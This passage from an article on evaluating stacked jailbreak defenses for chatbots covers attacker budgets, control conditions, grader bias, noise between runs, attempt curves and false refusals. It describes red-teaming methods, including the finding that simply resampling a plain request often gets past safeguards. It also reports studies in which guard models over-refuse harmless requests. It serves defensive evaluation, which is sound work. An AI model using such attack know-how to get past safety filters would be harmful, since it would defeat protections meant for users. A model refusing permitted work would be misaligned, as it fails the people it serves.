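The test should also give each member the input it would get in deployment. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that the measured benefit of one defense was significant in three of four settings or in none, depending only on which text filled an internal slot. A stronger attack would not have revealed this problem.

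The judge alone reduces the attacker's success rate from 80% to 40%, and the full stack reduces it to 38%. Comparing the stack only with the undefended chatbot would hide how little the combination adds to the judge. Allowing the attacker different numbers of attempts is also misleading. If the attacker gets 30 attempts against the stack (5% success) and 300 against the judge (40%), the stack looks eight times as secure.

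Published comparisons have this problem too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one that counted the first attack as successful on a request if any of 392 answers was harmful, but judged the second on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try will get at least one in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

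*RATION* (2026), which proposes access controls for agents, has the opposite imbalance. Its adaptive attackers got up to 200 runs per task against the new defense, while nobody tailored attacks to the older defenses in the comparison. *RATION* acknowledges that this may make the older defenses look less vulnerable than they are.

Evaluators should also test the judge alone on all prompts that beat the stack, in case the separate search against the judge missed any of them. Otherwise a weak search can make the judge look stronger than the stack that contains it.

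### Controls and noise

The undefended chatbot already resists the search on 20% of requests. Without this no-defense control, an evaluator who saw the search succeed on 78% of requests against the filter might credit the filter with stopping the other 22%.

The control also helps answer the objection that a failed attack proves only that nobody found a successful one. This is true, but some failures are better evidence than others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the chance q₁ that an attack campaign succeeds against a system with elevated risk with the chance q₀ that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the risk is elevated by

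(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a failed attack lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 10%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the probability falls only to 40%. If the attack also fails against the undefended chatbot, q₁ is probably low, and the attack's failure against the stack is hardly evidence of lower risk.

The graders need checking in every condition as well. If a grader recognizes a share t of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of failed ones, the measured success rate is

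t × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. A defense that changes how a chatbot words its answers could shift the measured rate in the same way.

Repeated runs show whether a small difference is more than noise. In the invented test, the three searches against the judge succeed on 43%, 38% and 39% of requests, and those against the stack on 34%, 41% and 39%. An evaluator who stopped after the first run would report a benefit of 9 points, but the average benefit is 2 points, well within the variation between runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs against an undefended model suggest that such noise can look like protection. An AI attacker's results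 also vary when the target is fixed. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, GPT-4o-mini fully exploited the same system in only 56% of its runs.

### Attack families, attempts and false refusals

If the evaluators ran only the search, they would conclude that the stack protects 62% of requests. Counting a request as beaten if either attack succeeds lowers this to 41%. Repeating one attack more often may not close the gap, because all its runs can miss the same weaknesses. Under Kaur's calculation, evaluators can multiply the evidence from several failed campaigns only if the campaigns are independent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends also testing whether attacks transfer from one defense to another.

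At 30 attempts, the filter reduces the search's success rate from 15% to 5%, but at 300 attempts it makes almost no difference. An evaluator who reported only one of these results would call the two defenses complementary at 30 attempts or the filter useless at 300. The curve shows that the filter mainly delays the attacker, which matters if the system bans users before they can make 300 attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an AI attacker change its approach after each response. The attacker's success rate is only 0% to 1% if they count just the first turn.

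The curve should include an attacker who repeats the original request without rewording it. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from a small Llama 2 model to each of 160 plain requests, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study reached 88%, though with a different grader. A limit on attempts may therefore stop more attacks than a defense against clever wording.

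The filter's advantage at 30 attempts comes with a rise in false refusals from 6% to 12%. Suppose the evaluators make the judge stricter until it also refuses 12% of harmless requests, and the search then succeeds on only 4% at 30 attempts. The stricter judge does slightly better than the stack without the filter. An evaluator who ignored false refusals would credit diversity with a benefit that comes from blocking more requests.

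Some defenses provide no benefit when evaluators count false refusals. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested five guard models around a model that reads images and text. That model refused 26% of harmless requests even without a guard. With false refusals capped at 35%, the best setting for four of the five guards blocked nothing.

### Uses for static statistics

Full adaptive tests take too much work to run on every possible stack, so static statistics are useful for deciding what to test. If a member's record matches the undefended model's on a varied set of attacks, that member is probably inactive. The four counts for a pair show how many known attacks each member catches that the other misses. If that number is zero for one member, that member may be redundant, and the developer needs some other reason to keep it.

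A shared miss proves that at least one input beats both members, and that input is a good starting point for the adaptive attack. Static tests are also easy enough to repeat after every update, and a sudden change in the counts can show when the adaptive test needs repeating.

A static sample is usually the right test for harmless requests, because ordinary users aren't trying to trigger refusals. Evaluators should still run that sample through the whole stack and not rely on separate tests of each defense.

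Static results still matter for attackers who paste old prompts without adapting them. In the invented stack, the filter catches 90 of the 100 old attacks that the judge misses. If most of the chatbot's attackers do this, the filter may be worth its extra false refusals, unless a stricter judge would catch the same attacks.
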